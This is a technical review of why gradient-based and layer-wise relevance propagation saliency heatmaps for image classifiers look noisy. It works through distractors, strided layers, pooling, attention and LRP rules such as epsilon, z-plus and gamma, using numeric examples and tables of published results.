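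*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps computed at different layers of several networks, including an adversarially trained ResNet50. A heatmap's insertion score is higher when restoring the highest-ranked pixels quickly restores the class score. The best insertion score for the adversarially trained network came from integrated gradients at the input pixels, while the best scores for the ordinary ResNet34 and ResNet50 came from hidden layers. This would be expected if adversarial training removes noise that otherwise spoils pixel-level maps. However, the adversarially trained network was much less accurate, classifying 57.9% of ImageNet images correctly compared with 76.2% for the ordinary ResNet50.

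### Weights that cancel distractors

A gradient can highlight an uninformative pixel even in a linear classifier with two inputs. Suppose a signal s determines the class, while a distractor d, such as the lighting, varies independently of it. Pixel one holds s + d and pixel two holds only d. The classifier can recover the signal by subtracting pixel two from pixel one, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The gradient of this output is 1 at pixel one and −1 at pixel two, so a heatmap of absolute values shows both pixels as equally bright, although pixel two holds no signal.

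The example follows from a general result in Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. They model an image as

x = a·s + A·d + noise,

where a is the pattern that the signal adds to the image and each column of A is the pattern that one distractor adds. A linear classifier with weights w recovers s only if w·a = 1 and w·A = 0. The second condition forces w to be at right angles to every distractor pattern, which can turn it away from the signal's own pattern. In the two-pixel case, the signal's pattern is (1, 0), the distractor's is (1, 1), and the weights must be (1, −1). Since the gradient of a linear classifier is w, it shows how the classifier extracts the signal, which may be quite different from where the signal is.

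Multiplying the gradient by the image doesn't help. If s = 2 and d = 3, the pixels are 5 and 3, and their contributions are 5 and −3. These add up to the correct score of 2, but both include the lighting.

Pixel two is useful only in combination with pixel one, but its attribution is still faithful to the classifier, since brightening that pixel alone lowers the score.

Kindermans and colleagues propose estimating the signal's pattern from data by regressing each input of a unit on the unit's output over many images. In the two-pixel case, pixel one rises by 1 for each unit increase in s and pixel two doesn't change on average, so the regression gives (1, 0).

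Kindermans and colleagues tried the rule on a small network for handwritten digits, adding increasing amounts of random noise to the images. The raw-gradient map had considerable background noise but stayed fairly stable. Gradient times input was very crisp on clean digits, where the background pixels are zero, and got worse as the images became noisier. The regression-based map concentrated on the centre of the image, where the digits differ. For a 4, it marked the gaps at the top and bottom, which would turn the digit into a 9 or an 8 if filled in. Kindermans and colleagues judged these maps by eye and called the evaluation preliminary. They show that distractors can put attribution on signal-free pixels, but nobody knows the true signal s and distractor d in an ordinary photograph, so the size of the effect there is unclear.

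### Patterns from strides and pooling

Convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through their layers, which leaves regular patterns in the gradient. They often shrink it with a stride-2 convolution, which moves its filter two pixels at a time, so pixels in even and odd positions are multiplied by different weights. Herdt and colleagues demonstrate this with a 16 × 16 image of ones and a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter covers each pixel once, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three. The heatmap therefore shows a regular grid of dots even though the image is uniform.

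A 1 × 1 filter with stride 2 skips three quarters of its inputs, so those positions receive no gradient through that layer. ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain such layers, according to *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023).

Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, the position of that value receives the whole gradient and its neighbours receive zero, whereas average pooling divides the gradient equally across the block. *Saliency strikes back* followed the gradient through a ResNet50 and found that its high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high frequencies. This part of the noise therefore comes from the architecture and appears even without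 training.

The paper's remedy, FORGrad, is a low-pass filter. It breaks the gradient down into spatial frequencies, removes those above a cut-off and reassembles the rest. The researchers chose the cut-off separately for each network and attribution method by maximising a faithfulness score, defined as the insertion score minus the deletion score, on a set of training images. They then tested it on 1,280 other images:

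| Method, ResNet50 | Faithfulness before filtering | Faithfulness after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Tuning the cut-off to this score favours the filter, even when the test images are separate. A second measure correlates the attribution of random sets of pixels with the effect of blanking them. Filtering changed the raw gradient's score on this measure from 0.40 to 0.39. The researchers discount that result because the measure gives higher scores to random maps with more high-frequency content.

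They also argue that the removed frequencies are uninformative, because the filtered gradient predicts the effect of a small change in the image almost as well as the full gradient. This result depends on the changes used in the test. Brightening a whole region hardly tests a pattern that alternates between neighbouring pixels. In the 16 × 16 example, brightening only the pixels with a gradient of −1 lowers the output. The unfiltered map shows this effect, but a strong low-pass filter would hide it.

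Herdt and colleagues changed the network instead of the heatmap. They replaced every stride-2 convolution except the first with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth downsampling step between them, and trained the replacements to reproduce the original layers' outputs. ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and the checkerboard pattern in hidden-layer heatmaps became weaker. For DeepLIFT maps of the ImageNet networks, the insertion score improved by 2.14% on average, but the deletion score, where lower is better, rose by 11.8%. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strides may make the original network depend more on some positions than others, while the replacement uses them more evenly. If so, the checkerboard pattern partly reflected how the original network worked.

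### Patches and attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, converts each patch into a list of numbers and mixes the lists through attention. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) traces the noise in the transformer's pixel maps to two sources. One is a grid-like pattern that comes from the patches and the attention and changes little from image to image.

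The other source of noise is that attention weights depend on the image. Wróbel and colleagues write a layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is the weights the layer applies to input X and B is a bias. By the product rule, the derivative is L(X) plus a second term, X multiplied by the derivative of L(X). This second term can be erratic even when the weights barely change. For example, if F(x) = w(x)·x with w(x) = 1 + 0.01·sin(100x), the weight stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but near x = 1 the derivative swings between about 0 and 2.

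A ReLU can be written in the same form, with a weight of 0 or 1. That weight is constant except where it switches, so the second part is zero everywhere else. Attention can therefore make the gradient fluctuate in a way that ReLUs don't.

DAVE drops the second part of the derivative, which measures how a pixel changes the attention weights. It computes maps for slightly rotated and shifted copies of the image, moves each map back into place and averages them, which weakens any grid that stayed fixed while the image moved. It also averages over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, and multiplies the result by the image. Wróbel and colleagues report maps that are more stable and spatially precise than those of earlier methods. However, without the second part of the derivative, the result no longer measures sensitivity, and a pixel that mattered mainly by redirecting attention could be missing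 from the map.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes a related texture in gradient maps from Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. The maps showed fine patterns aligned with those windows, though the paper presents this as a visual observation and not a measurement.

Vision transformers don't necessarily have more scattered maps overall than convolutional networks. On ImageNet, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured an average frequency of 0.222 for a transformer's raw gradient and 0.263 for a ResNet50's. SmoothGrad lowered the ResNet50's figure to 0.247 but the transformer's only to 0.221. Low-pass filtering also had a weaker effect on the transformer in *Saliency strikes back*. Mehrpanah and colleagues then trained two transformers from scratch on Imagenette. The one with ReLUs scored 0.239, and the one with GELU, a smooth activation, scored 0.248. Their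 theory predicted the opposite order, so the corners of the ReLU are probably not the main source of scatter in these networks.

### Depth, width and nonlinearity

Woerl and colleagues tested which design choices make heatmaps vary between retrained networks. They used Fashion-MNIST so they could train many small networks, with one to four convolutional layers and between 4 and 128 filters in the first layer. They built versions with and without ReLUs and with and without max-pooling, and trained 20 copies of each.

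The signal-to-noise ratio fell with depth and rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, as one would expect if a wide network averages over many separate computations. Adding a nonlinearity caused the largest drop, and ReLUs and max-pooling had similar effects.

One likely reason the maps differ between copies is that training can reach different solutions. Training the simplest linear classifiers is a convex problem with no inferior local solutions, so the copies end up nearly the same. Deep networks without ReLUs are also linear functions of the image, but their extra layers make training non-convex and create many possible solutions. Their maps varied more, so nonlinearity explains only part of the variation. Woerl and colleagues couldn't tell whether the copies reached different solutions or the networks amplified small numerical differences.

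The training recipe mattered less. On Imagenette, a ResNet18 had a ratio of 0.694 with batch normalisation and 0.702 with instance normalisation, which rescales each image separately. A slower, more conventional training procedure gave a ratio of 0.79.

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth had little effect on the high-frequency content of single heatmaps, while batch normalisation increased it substantially. This doesn't contradict Woerl and colleagues, because the highlighted pixels may vary more between deeper networks without any one map becoming more scattered.

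### Which experiments separate the causes

A linear classifier has no abrupt slopes and no saturation, so any attribution it gives to signal-free pixels must come from its weights, as in the distractor example. SmoothGrad can't remove that attribution because every noisy copy of the image has the same gradient, so averaging them changes nothing. For the same reason, it can't remove the grid of dots from the stride-2 filter. Any dots that SmoothGrad does remove from a heatmap must have depended on the exact pixel values.

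An untrained ResNet50 has learned neither the classes nor the distractors, so the high frequencies in its gradients can't come from weights that have learned to cancel something. Changing one component at a time gives more direct evidence. Replacing ReLUs with softplus reduced high-frequency content, as did replacing max-pooling with average pooling, so both ReLUs and max-pooling contribute to the scatter. Softplus lowered the average frequency from 0.390 to 0.202, but this doesn't mean ReLUs cause half the noise, because even a perfect map of an object would have an average frequency above zero.

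Some of the proposed causes overlap. Max-pooling also acts as a switch, since a small change in the image can make a different position the largest in its block and send the gradient there. A network that subtracts the lighting from an object has to let background values through its ReLUs, so some of the background features that Kim and colleagues regard as irrelevant may serve this purpose. None of these experiments varied all the causes within one network, so they don't show how much each contributes to an ordinary heatmap.

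### What smoothing costs

Smoothing can erase real evidence along with the noise. If the two pixels in the distractor example are neighbours, a filter that averages them turns the gradient (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the pixel that holds the signal no longer appears in the map.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measure an "explanation gap", the difference between the average frequency of a method's heatmap and that of the raw gradient. They compared several methods on two small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, one with ReLUs and one with softplus.

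| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave the smoothest maps and had the largest gaps. But the gap compares only frequencies, so two heatmaps could highlight entirely different objects and still have a gap of zero. The small gaps for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT therefore don't show that these methods are faithful. The raw gradient also has a gap of zero by definition, so no smoothed map can score better, even though Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improves the prediction of large changes.

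Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for debugging a misclassification and more for studying patterns in the data, where agreement between networks matters. But smoothing doesn't always increase that agreement. Smoothing with noise at 15% of the pixel range doubled the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels of their two ResNet50s, from 0.061 to 0.122. For a Swin transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, the overlap rose from 0.047 to 0.100, but the structural similarity stayed at 0.201.

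Another option, based on the softplus columns in the table, is to train a smoother network and plot its raw gradient. This halves the average frequency without introducing a gap, because the heatmap is the exact gradient of the network it explains. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that smoother activations lowered validation accuracy. The method also requires training a new network, so it can't explain a decision that an existing ReLU classifier has already made.

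## Why relevance heatmaps look noisy

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among that unit's inputs, and so on down to the pixels. The method needs no derivatives, yet its basic form also tends to give scattered heatmaps. The divisions in its formula usually cancel out in a ReLU network, so they are unlikely to be the cause there, although they are a common explanation.

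### How relevance reaches the pixels

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder et al., 2015) introduced LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. The main constraint is conservation, which requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the output score.

Conservation alone doesn't make a heatmap meaningful. Suppose a unit has relevance 1 and receives contributions of +10, −9 and −0.9. Dividing the relevance in proportion to their absolute values gives the inputs about 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. These shares add up to 1, but the two inputs that pushed the unit down now appear to support it. Bach and colleagues give a rule of this kind as an example that conserves relevance but is unrealistic for many problems.

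Their basic rule keeps the signs. Let aⱼ be the activation of unit j, wⱼₖ the weight from unit j to unit k in the layer above, and zₖ the sum that unit k computes before its ReLU. Unit j then receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼ · wⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ.

The fraction is unit j's share of the total input to unit k. The share is negative if unit j's contribution and the total have opposite signs. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, and an inactive unit has no relevance to pass on.

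The sum zₖ includes the bias, so the bias receives a share of the relevance. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), which applies LRP to networks for sequences, treats the bias as an extra input fixed at 1. This input keeps its relevance because it has no lower layer to pass it to. The pixel scores therefore generally add up to the logit only if all biases are zero. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) suggest setting the biases to zero to check the code.

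### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives exactly the same heatmap as gradient times input, provided the network has no biases or the rule counts them as inputs. Kindermans and colleagues prove this one layer at a time:

1. At the output, the relevance is the logit. This equals the logit times its derivative with respect to itself, which is 1.
2. Suppose that each unit k in some layer has relevance Rₖ = aₖ · gₖ, where gₖ is the derivative of the logit with respect to aₖ. If the unit is active, aₖ = zₖ, because a ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged.
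3. The basic rule gives unit j in the layer below the sum of (aⱼ · wⱼₖ / zₖ) · aₖ · gₖ over the active units k. The activation aₖ cancels the denominator zₖ, leaving aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · gₖ.
4. By the chain rule, Σₖ wⱼₖ · gₖ is the derivative gⱼ. Unit j therefore has relevance aⱼ · gⱼ, and the same argument applies to the next layer down.

The resulting relevance of pixel i is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Max-pooling doesn't change this, because it passes relevance back the same way it passes back the gradient. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf therefore class the basic rule as a gradient-based method in *When Explanations Lie* (2020).

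The relevance map inherits the gradient's noise, including the jumps when ReLUs switch on or off, the weights that cancel distractors and the grid patterns from strided layers. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the basic rule still correctly breaks down the linear function that the network applies to the image, but that it treats everything in the image as signal. They consider this assumption safer in the higher layers, which contain less noise, than near the pixels.

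### Large contributions that nearly cancel

The three contributions above, +10, −9 and −0.9, add up to only 0.1. To distribute a relevance of 1, the basic rule multiplies each contribution by 1/0.1, which gives the inputs relevances of 100, −90 and −9. The total is still 1, but if these inputs were pixels, the heatmap would show a strong red dot and a strong blue one.

The score of −90 predicts the effect of removing its input better than the score of 100 does. If the logit's sensitivity to the unit stays the same, removing the −9 raises the unit's activation from 0.1 to 9.1 and the logit by 90, as the score implies. Removing the +10 makes the sum negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and the logit falls by only 1, not 100.

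Under the basic rule, a unit's relevance is its activation times its gradient. A unit with activation 0.1 and relevance 1 must have a gradient of 10, and if its activation shrinks, its relevance shrinks too. The small denominator therefore doesn't explain these scores, although Bach and colleagues warn that relevance can grow without bound when zₖ is small, and Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call division by small values the main drawback of current LRP methods. The table shows what happens as the third contribution brings the sum closer to zero.

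| Third contribution | Activation | Relevance at gradient 10 | Resulting scores | Scores if relevance stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 100, −90, −9 | 100, −90, −9 |
| −0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100, −90, −9.9 | 1,000, −900, −99 |
| −0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 100, −90, −9.99 | 10,000, −9,000, −999 |

The scores hardly change as the denominator falls by a factor of 100. They are large because the contributions of 10 and −9 are large and the gradient multiplies them by 10. Arras and colleagues point out that one can compute the same map as gradient times input, without any division, so division can't be the source of its noise.

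A sum near zero does make the map unstable, but for a different reason. If the third contribution were −1.001, the sum would be −0.001, the unit would switch off, and the scores of 100 and −90 would vanish. The raw gradient jumps in the same way.

### When the division does cause a blow-up

Scores become extremely large, as in the last column of the table, only if a unit's denominator approaches zero while its relevance stays substantial. This can happen in several ways.

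One is an activation function that doesn't output zero for an input of zero. Ancona and colleagues show that the basic rule amounts to replacing the derivative of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU that ratio is always 1. But for an input of 0.01, a sigmoid outputs about 0.5, a ratio of 50, and softplus outputs about 0.7, a ratio of 70. On networks with these functions, they found that a stabilised version of the rule gave no meaningful maps and concentrated the attribution on a few pixels. They suspect that these ratios are the reason. Softplus can therefore make LRP worse even though it can make the raw gradient smoother.

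Leaving the bias out of the denominator has a similar effect. Suppose the unit with contributions of 10, −9 and −0.9 also has a bias of 0.9, so its activation is 1, and suppose its gradient is also 1. Including the bias gives the inputs scores of 10, −9 and −0.9. Dividing by the sum of the contributions alone, which is 0.1, gives 100, −90 and −9.

Some combinations of rules across layers can also make relevance blow up. The w² rule, which Kindermans and colleagues discuss, distributes relevance according to squared weights, so a barely active unit can receive as much as a strongly active one. Applying the basic rule in the next layer down would then divide that relevance by a tiny sum. The z-plus rule, which uses only positive contributions, avoids this problem because it gives each unit relevance in proportion to its activation.

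Skip connections create the same risk. Suppose a skip connection carries the value 5 and the layers it bypasses add 0.01. The basic rule treats this as an ordinary sum, so with a gradient of 1 the two branches receive relevance of 5 and 0.01. If a program instead splits the relevance equally, the small branch gets about 2.5. If that branch's 0.01 is the sum of 10, −9 and −0.99, the basic rule then gives those three terms scores of roughly 2,500, −2,250 and −250.

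### The epsilon rule

Bach and colleagues proposed the epsilon rule, which keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a small constant ε to zₖ if zₖ is positive and subtracting it if zₖ is negative. With ε = 0.25, the denominator in the three-contribution example rises from 0.1 to 0.35, and the scores become about 28.6, −25.7 and −2.6. They add up to 0.29, so 71% of the unit's relevance is lost.

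The rule shrinks all three scores by the same factor, so they oppose each other just as much as before, but it changes how much this unit counts relative to others. A unit with the same relevance whose contributions summed to 10 would pass on 98% of it. The rule therefore fades out units whose contributions are weak or nearly cancel, and a large ε leaves only the strongest parts of the map.

It also softens the jump at the ReLU's threshold. In the last row of the table, where the activation is 0.001 and the relevance 0.01, the scores become about 0.40, −0.36 and −0.04, so the unit has almost disappeared from the map by the time it switches off. This fits a result in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which applied the rule with ε = 0.1 to a ReLU network trained on a simple chaotic system with three variables. The scores resembled gradient times input, and the paper says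 the fairly large ε made the redistribution smoother.

The right value of ε depends on the scale of the activations, because 0.25 would have little effect in a layer whose sums are around 100. Arras and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary and warn that it may add noise or dampen the explanation. They consider avoiding this choice an advantage of computing the basic rule as gradient times input.

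### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru removed the division by zₖ. Their method, Relative LRP, assigns each input its contribution times the unit's relevance, divided by the number of inputs. In a fully connected layer, the three contributions in the example become 3.3, −3 and −0.3, and no parameter needs tuning.

Nyiri and Gibaru describe relevance as conserved up to a common factor, but the factor differs from unit to unit. The unit in the example passes on only 0.03 in total. With the same relevance and number of inputs, a unit whose contributions summed to 10 would pass on 100 times as much. Like the epsilon rule, Relative LRP gives more weight to units with large sums and leaves the opposing pattern within each unit unchanged. It also differs from gradient times input because it multiplies by the activations again at every layer.

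They tested Relative LRP by keeping only the inputs with the highest relevance, setting the rest to zero and checking whether the network still chose the right class. One network, which used the convolutional layers of VGG16 to tell cats from dogs, was 98% accurate on 5,000 test images. With 15% of the inputs left, it was 81% accurate using Relative LRP and 62% accurate using the best of the other LRP rules, where guessing would give 50%. Relative LRP also did best on VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50 with two images from each of 1,000 classes. The epsilon rule did worst on the VGG networks, with about 2.5% accuracy when a quarter of the pixels remained.

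These results don't show that avoiding division made the difference. The comparisons were with other LRP rules. Gradient times input would have been a better test because it is the basic rule without the division. The formulas printed for the basic and epsilon rules also leave out the bias, and this omission can cause a blow-up. The epsilon formula adds ε even when the sum is negative, so a sum of −0.01 and an ε of 0.01 would give a denominator of zero. If the code follows these formulas, part of the advantage may come from how the other LRP rules were implemented.

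On ResNet50, the epsilon rule overflowed unless ε was greater than 1, and values that large gave poor maps. Nyiri and Gibaru attribute the overflow to repeated division by small values. But a consistent epsilon rule shouldn't overflow this way in a ReLU network, because it multiplies the gradient at each active unit by a factor between 0 and 1. The overflow therefore suggests that relevance no longer scaled with activation, perhaps because of the biases or the skip connections.

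Relative LRP still requires division at skip connections. The two branches can return relevance on very different scales, which left visible artefacts in the maps. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each branch so that its total relevance is the same at both ends, and they acknowledge that this is an exception to their rule against dividing by small values.

### Splitting relevance at skip connections

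*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance between the two branches in proportion to the absolute values of their outputs. If the skip connection carries 5 and the other branch −4.9, the sum is 0.1. For a relevance of 1, the basic rule would give the branches 50 and −49, while the absolute split gives them about 0.51 and 0.49. The absolute split can't cause a blow-up at this step because neither share can exceed the original relevance. But it counts the branch that almost cancelled the signal as support, the same flaw that Bach and colleagues saw in sharing by absolute value.

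Otsuki and colleagues checked conservation on 100 ImageNet images and found that the relevance at each of three depths of a ResNet50 added up to the predicted probability every time. Splitting the relevance equally would also pass this check, so passing it confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of split.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, their method's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.545, compared with 0.371 for Grad-CAM and 0.011 for an earlier form of LRP. The absolute split explains little of this gain, since an equal split scored 0.517. Sending no relevance through the skip connections that leave their input unchanged gave a score of 0.510 with either split.

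Rounding the heatmap to eight levels as a final step had a larger effect, raising the score from 0.376 to 0.510 in one version of the method. Rounding adds no information about the classifier, and it creates ties, so the score depends partly on the order in which the test restores or removes tied pixels. All these versions also used the z-plus rule in the other layers, so the comparison doesn't show how the absolute split would work with the basic rule.

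## Keeping only positive contributions

Methods usually clean up a scattered heatmap by discarding negative values, but they differ in where they do this. Some programs set negative values to zero only in the finished map. A positive-only rule drops negative gradients or negative contributions at every layer on the way back to the pixels. Dropping negative gradients gives a different heatmap from dropping negative contributions, because an input can have a positive gradient without making a positive contribution, and the reverse.

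### Where each method drops negative values

The simplest option is to clip negative attributions when displaying the heatmap. After the backward pass, every attribution R becomes max(R, 0), so blue (negative) pixels turn blank and red (positive) pixels stay the same. Grad-CAM ends with this step.

Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and RectGrad instead change what happens at each ReLU during the backward pass. Let z be the ReLU's input, a its output and g the gradient arriving from the layer above. Let 1[…] equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

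| Method | Value passed back through the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | g · 1[z > 0] |
| Deconvolution | g · 1[g > 0] |
| Guided backpropagation | g · 1[z > 0] · 1[g > 0] |
| RectGrad | g · 1[a·g > τ] |

Four ReLUs are enough to tell the rules apart. The RectGrad column uses a threshold τ of 1.

| ReLU input | Arriving gradient | Raw gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation | RectGrad |
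|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution ignores whether the ReLU was active, so it lets a gradient through in the last row. RectGrad also blocks the gradient at the second ReLU, where the activation times the gradient is only 0.3. In practice, RectGrad sets τ separately for each layer, as a chosen percentile of all the products a·g in that layer. At the pixels, it multiplies the gradient by the image and drops the negative products.

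Kim and colleagues prove that RectGrad with τ = 0 gives the same map as guided backpropagation multiplied by the image and clipped at zero. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the product of activation and gradient, a·g, is positive exactly when the ReLU is active and the gradient is positive. Adding a tiny constant to every activation turns the rule into deconvolution, because a·g then has the same sign as the gradient even at an inactive ReLU.

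Guided backpropagation and deconvolution can still produce negative pixel values because the last backward step multiplies by the first layer's weights, and no ReLU follows it. If a first-layer unit has a gradient of 2 and its weight from some pixel is −3, the unit contributes −6 to that pixel's value.

The z-plus rule drops negatives when it divides relevance. Write cⱼₖ for the contribution aⱼ·wⱼₖ of unit j to unit k, c⁺ for max(c, 0) and c⁻ for min(c, 0). Unit j receives

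Rⱼ = Σₖ (cⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ cᵢₖ⁺) · Rₖ.

This rule is the same as LRP alpha-1 beta-0. Sixt and colleagues point out that excitation backpropagation and deep Taylor decomposition also use it. Excitation backpropagation treats the shares as probabilities, while deep Taylor decomposition derives them by approximating each unit with a linear function.

Deep Taylor decomposition needs another rule at the pixels, which can be negative. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give its formula. If pixel i has the value xᵢ and can range from lᵢ to hᵢ, it receives relevance from unit k in proportion to

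xᵢ·wᵢₖ − lᵢ·wᵢₖ⁺ − hᵢ·wᵢₖ⁻.

The last two terms subtract the lowest contribution the pixel could have made, so the result is never negative, but it can be positive even for a pixel that lowered the unit's sum. With a weight of −2 and a range from −1 to 1, a pixel value of 0.5 contributes −1. The lowest possible contribution is −2, so the pixel gets a credit of 1 before normalisation. The rule therefore produces a map with no negative values without removing the pixels that were evidence against the class.

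### Gradients, weights and contributions with different signs

Kim and colleagues explain their choice of criterion with the function f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄, evaluated at (3, 2, 1, 0).

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| a₂ | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| a₃ | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| a₄ | 0 | 1000 | 0 |

Suppose only one unit may pass its gradient on. Choosing the largest activation selects a₁, and choosing the largest gradient selects a₄, which contributed nothing. Choosing the largest absolute contribution selects a₃, whose contribution is negative. RectGrad chooses the largest positive contribution, which selects a₂.

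Ruling out a₄ is easy, but the choice between a₂ and a₃ depends on what the reader wants to know. Kim and colleagues argue that a classifier picks the class with the largest logit, so the important units are the ones that add most to it, and a₃ adds least. That is reasonable for someone looking for evidence for the class. But a₃ is the reason f is −77, so a map that leaves it out won't help someone who wants to know why the score is so low.

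The positive-only rules also give different results here. Z-plus gives a₁ and a₂ shares of 3/23 and 20/23, or 0.13 and 0.87. Guided backpropagation passes gradients of 1 and 10 through the same two units. Deconvolution passes those gradients and also the 1,000 at a₄, which would dominate both.

Keeping only positive weights gives a different result from keeping only positive contributions only when the input can be negative. Inputs can't be negative after a ReLU, but pixel values can, and a pixel value of −0.5 with a weight of −2 contributes +1.

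Weights and gradients also differ because two negative weights in a row multiply to a positive gradient. Suppose a pixel has a weight of −3 into an active hidden unit, and that unit has a weight of −2 into the logit. Brightening the pixel weakens a unit that was lowering the logit, so the raw gradient is +6. Guided backpropagation sets the negative gradient at the hidden unit to zero, and z-plus gives the unit no relevance, so neither method credits the pixel through this path. A positive-only map therefore omits evidence that raises the score by removing counter-evidence.

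### Why the heatmap becomes cleaner

Large scores of opposite sign are one source of noise in relevance maps. For example, a unit with a relevance of 1 might have inputs that contribute +10, −9 and −0.9. The basic rule divides each contribution by their sum, 0.1, so the inputs receive relevances of 100, −90 and −9. The z-plus rule keeps only the positive contribution, so they receive 1, 0 and 0.

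Clipping the basic rule's scores afterwards gives 100, 0 and 0. The same input has the only nonzero score, but that score is 100 times larger than under z-plus. A neighboring unit may also have a relevance of 1 but only a single contribution of +10, so its input gets a score of 1 under either rule. In the clipped map, the first input is a very bright dot and the second is almost invisible, while z-plus makes them equally bright.

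Z-plus can't produce such dots because every share lies between 0 and 1, and the shares from each unit add up to 1. Each step back redistributes positive amounts and never subtracts one from another. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) proves that if the backward pass starts with a relevance of 1, the attributions in every layer are non-negative and sum to at most 1, however large the weights. The corresponding limit for the raw gradient is the product of the sizes of the weight matrices from all the layers.

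Removing negative contributions also makes the scores of neighbouring pixels more alike. Filters overlap, so two neighbours feed mostly the same units. Suppose one pixel receives 3, −2, 1 and −2 from four units and its neighbour receives 3, −1, 2 and −2. The totals are 0 and 2, so one pixel is blank and the other is not. With the negative amounts removed, the totals are 4 and 5. However, sums of random positive numbers would also be similar, so a smooth heatmap is not by itself evidence that the right pixels get the credit.

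Z-plus also reduces the jump in scores when a ReLU switches off. When the unit's activation is 0.001 and its relevance is 0.01, the basic rule still gives scores near 100 and −90. Z-plus gives 0.01, 0 and 0, so the scores change little when the unit switches off.

Zheng and colleagues offer another explanation, which also covers guided backpropagation and RectGrad. They group these methods with z-plus as "negative filtering rules" and prove that each makes the backward signal more like the layer's activations. A ReLU is active only when its weights roughly match its inputs. Adding up the weights of active units, each multiplied by a positive factor, therefore gives a pattern that resembles the input, while negative factors reduce the resemblance.

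Suppose a two-pixel image has the values (1, 1), and two active units have the weights (2, 0) and (0, 1) and gradients of 1 and −1. The raw gradient at the pixels is (2, −1). Guided backpropagation drops the second unit because its gradient is negative, which gives (2, 0). The cosine of the angle between map and image rises from 0.32 to 0.71, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

This helps explain why positive-only maps often look like line drawings of the object. A viewer sees familiar edges and judges the map clean, but the edges may come from the image and provide little information about the classifier's decision.

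### Rules that keep some negative relevance

The alpha-beta rule of Bach and colleagues treats positive and negative contributions as separate pools:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · cⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ cᵢₖ⁺ − β · cⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢ cᵢₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1.

Setting β to 0 gives z-plus. Some papers, including Nyiri and Gibaru's, write β with the opposite sign, so the condition becomes α + β = 1.

The gamma rule leaves all contributions in one pool but enlarges the positive ones by a factor of 1 + γ:

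Rⱼ = Σₖ ((cⱼₖ + γ·cⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ (cᵢₖ + γ·cᵢₖ⁺)) · Rₖ.

With γ = 0.25, the contribution of +10 becomes 12.5 and the sum, which is the denominator, rises from 0.1 to 2.6. This increase causes most of the reduction in noise. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the three contributions, again with a relevance of 1.

| Rule | +10 | −9 | −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule (γ = 0) | 100 | −90 | −9 |
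| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 4.81 | −3.46 | −0.35 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.98 | −0.89 | −0.09 |
| Alpha-2 beta-1 | 2 | −0.91 | −0.09 |
| Gamma, γ = 10 | 1.10 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
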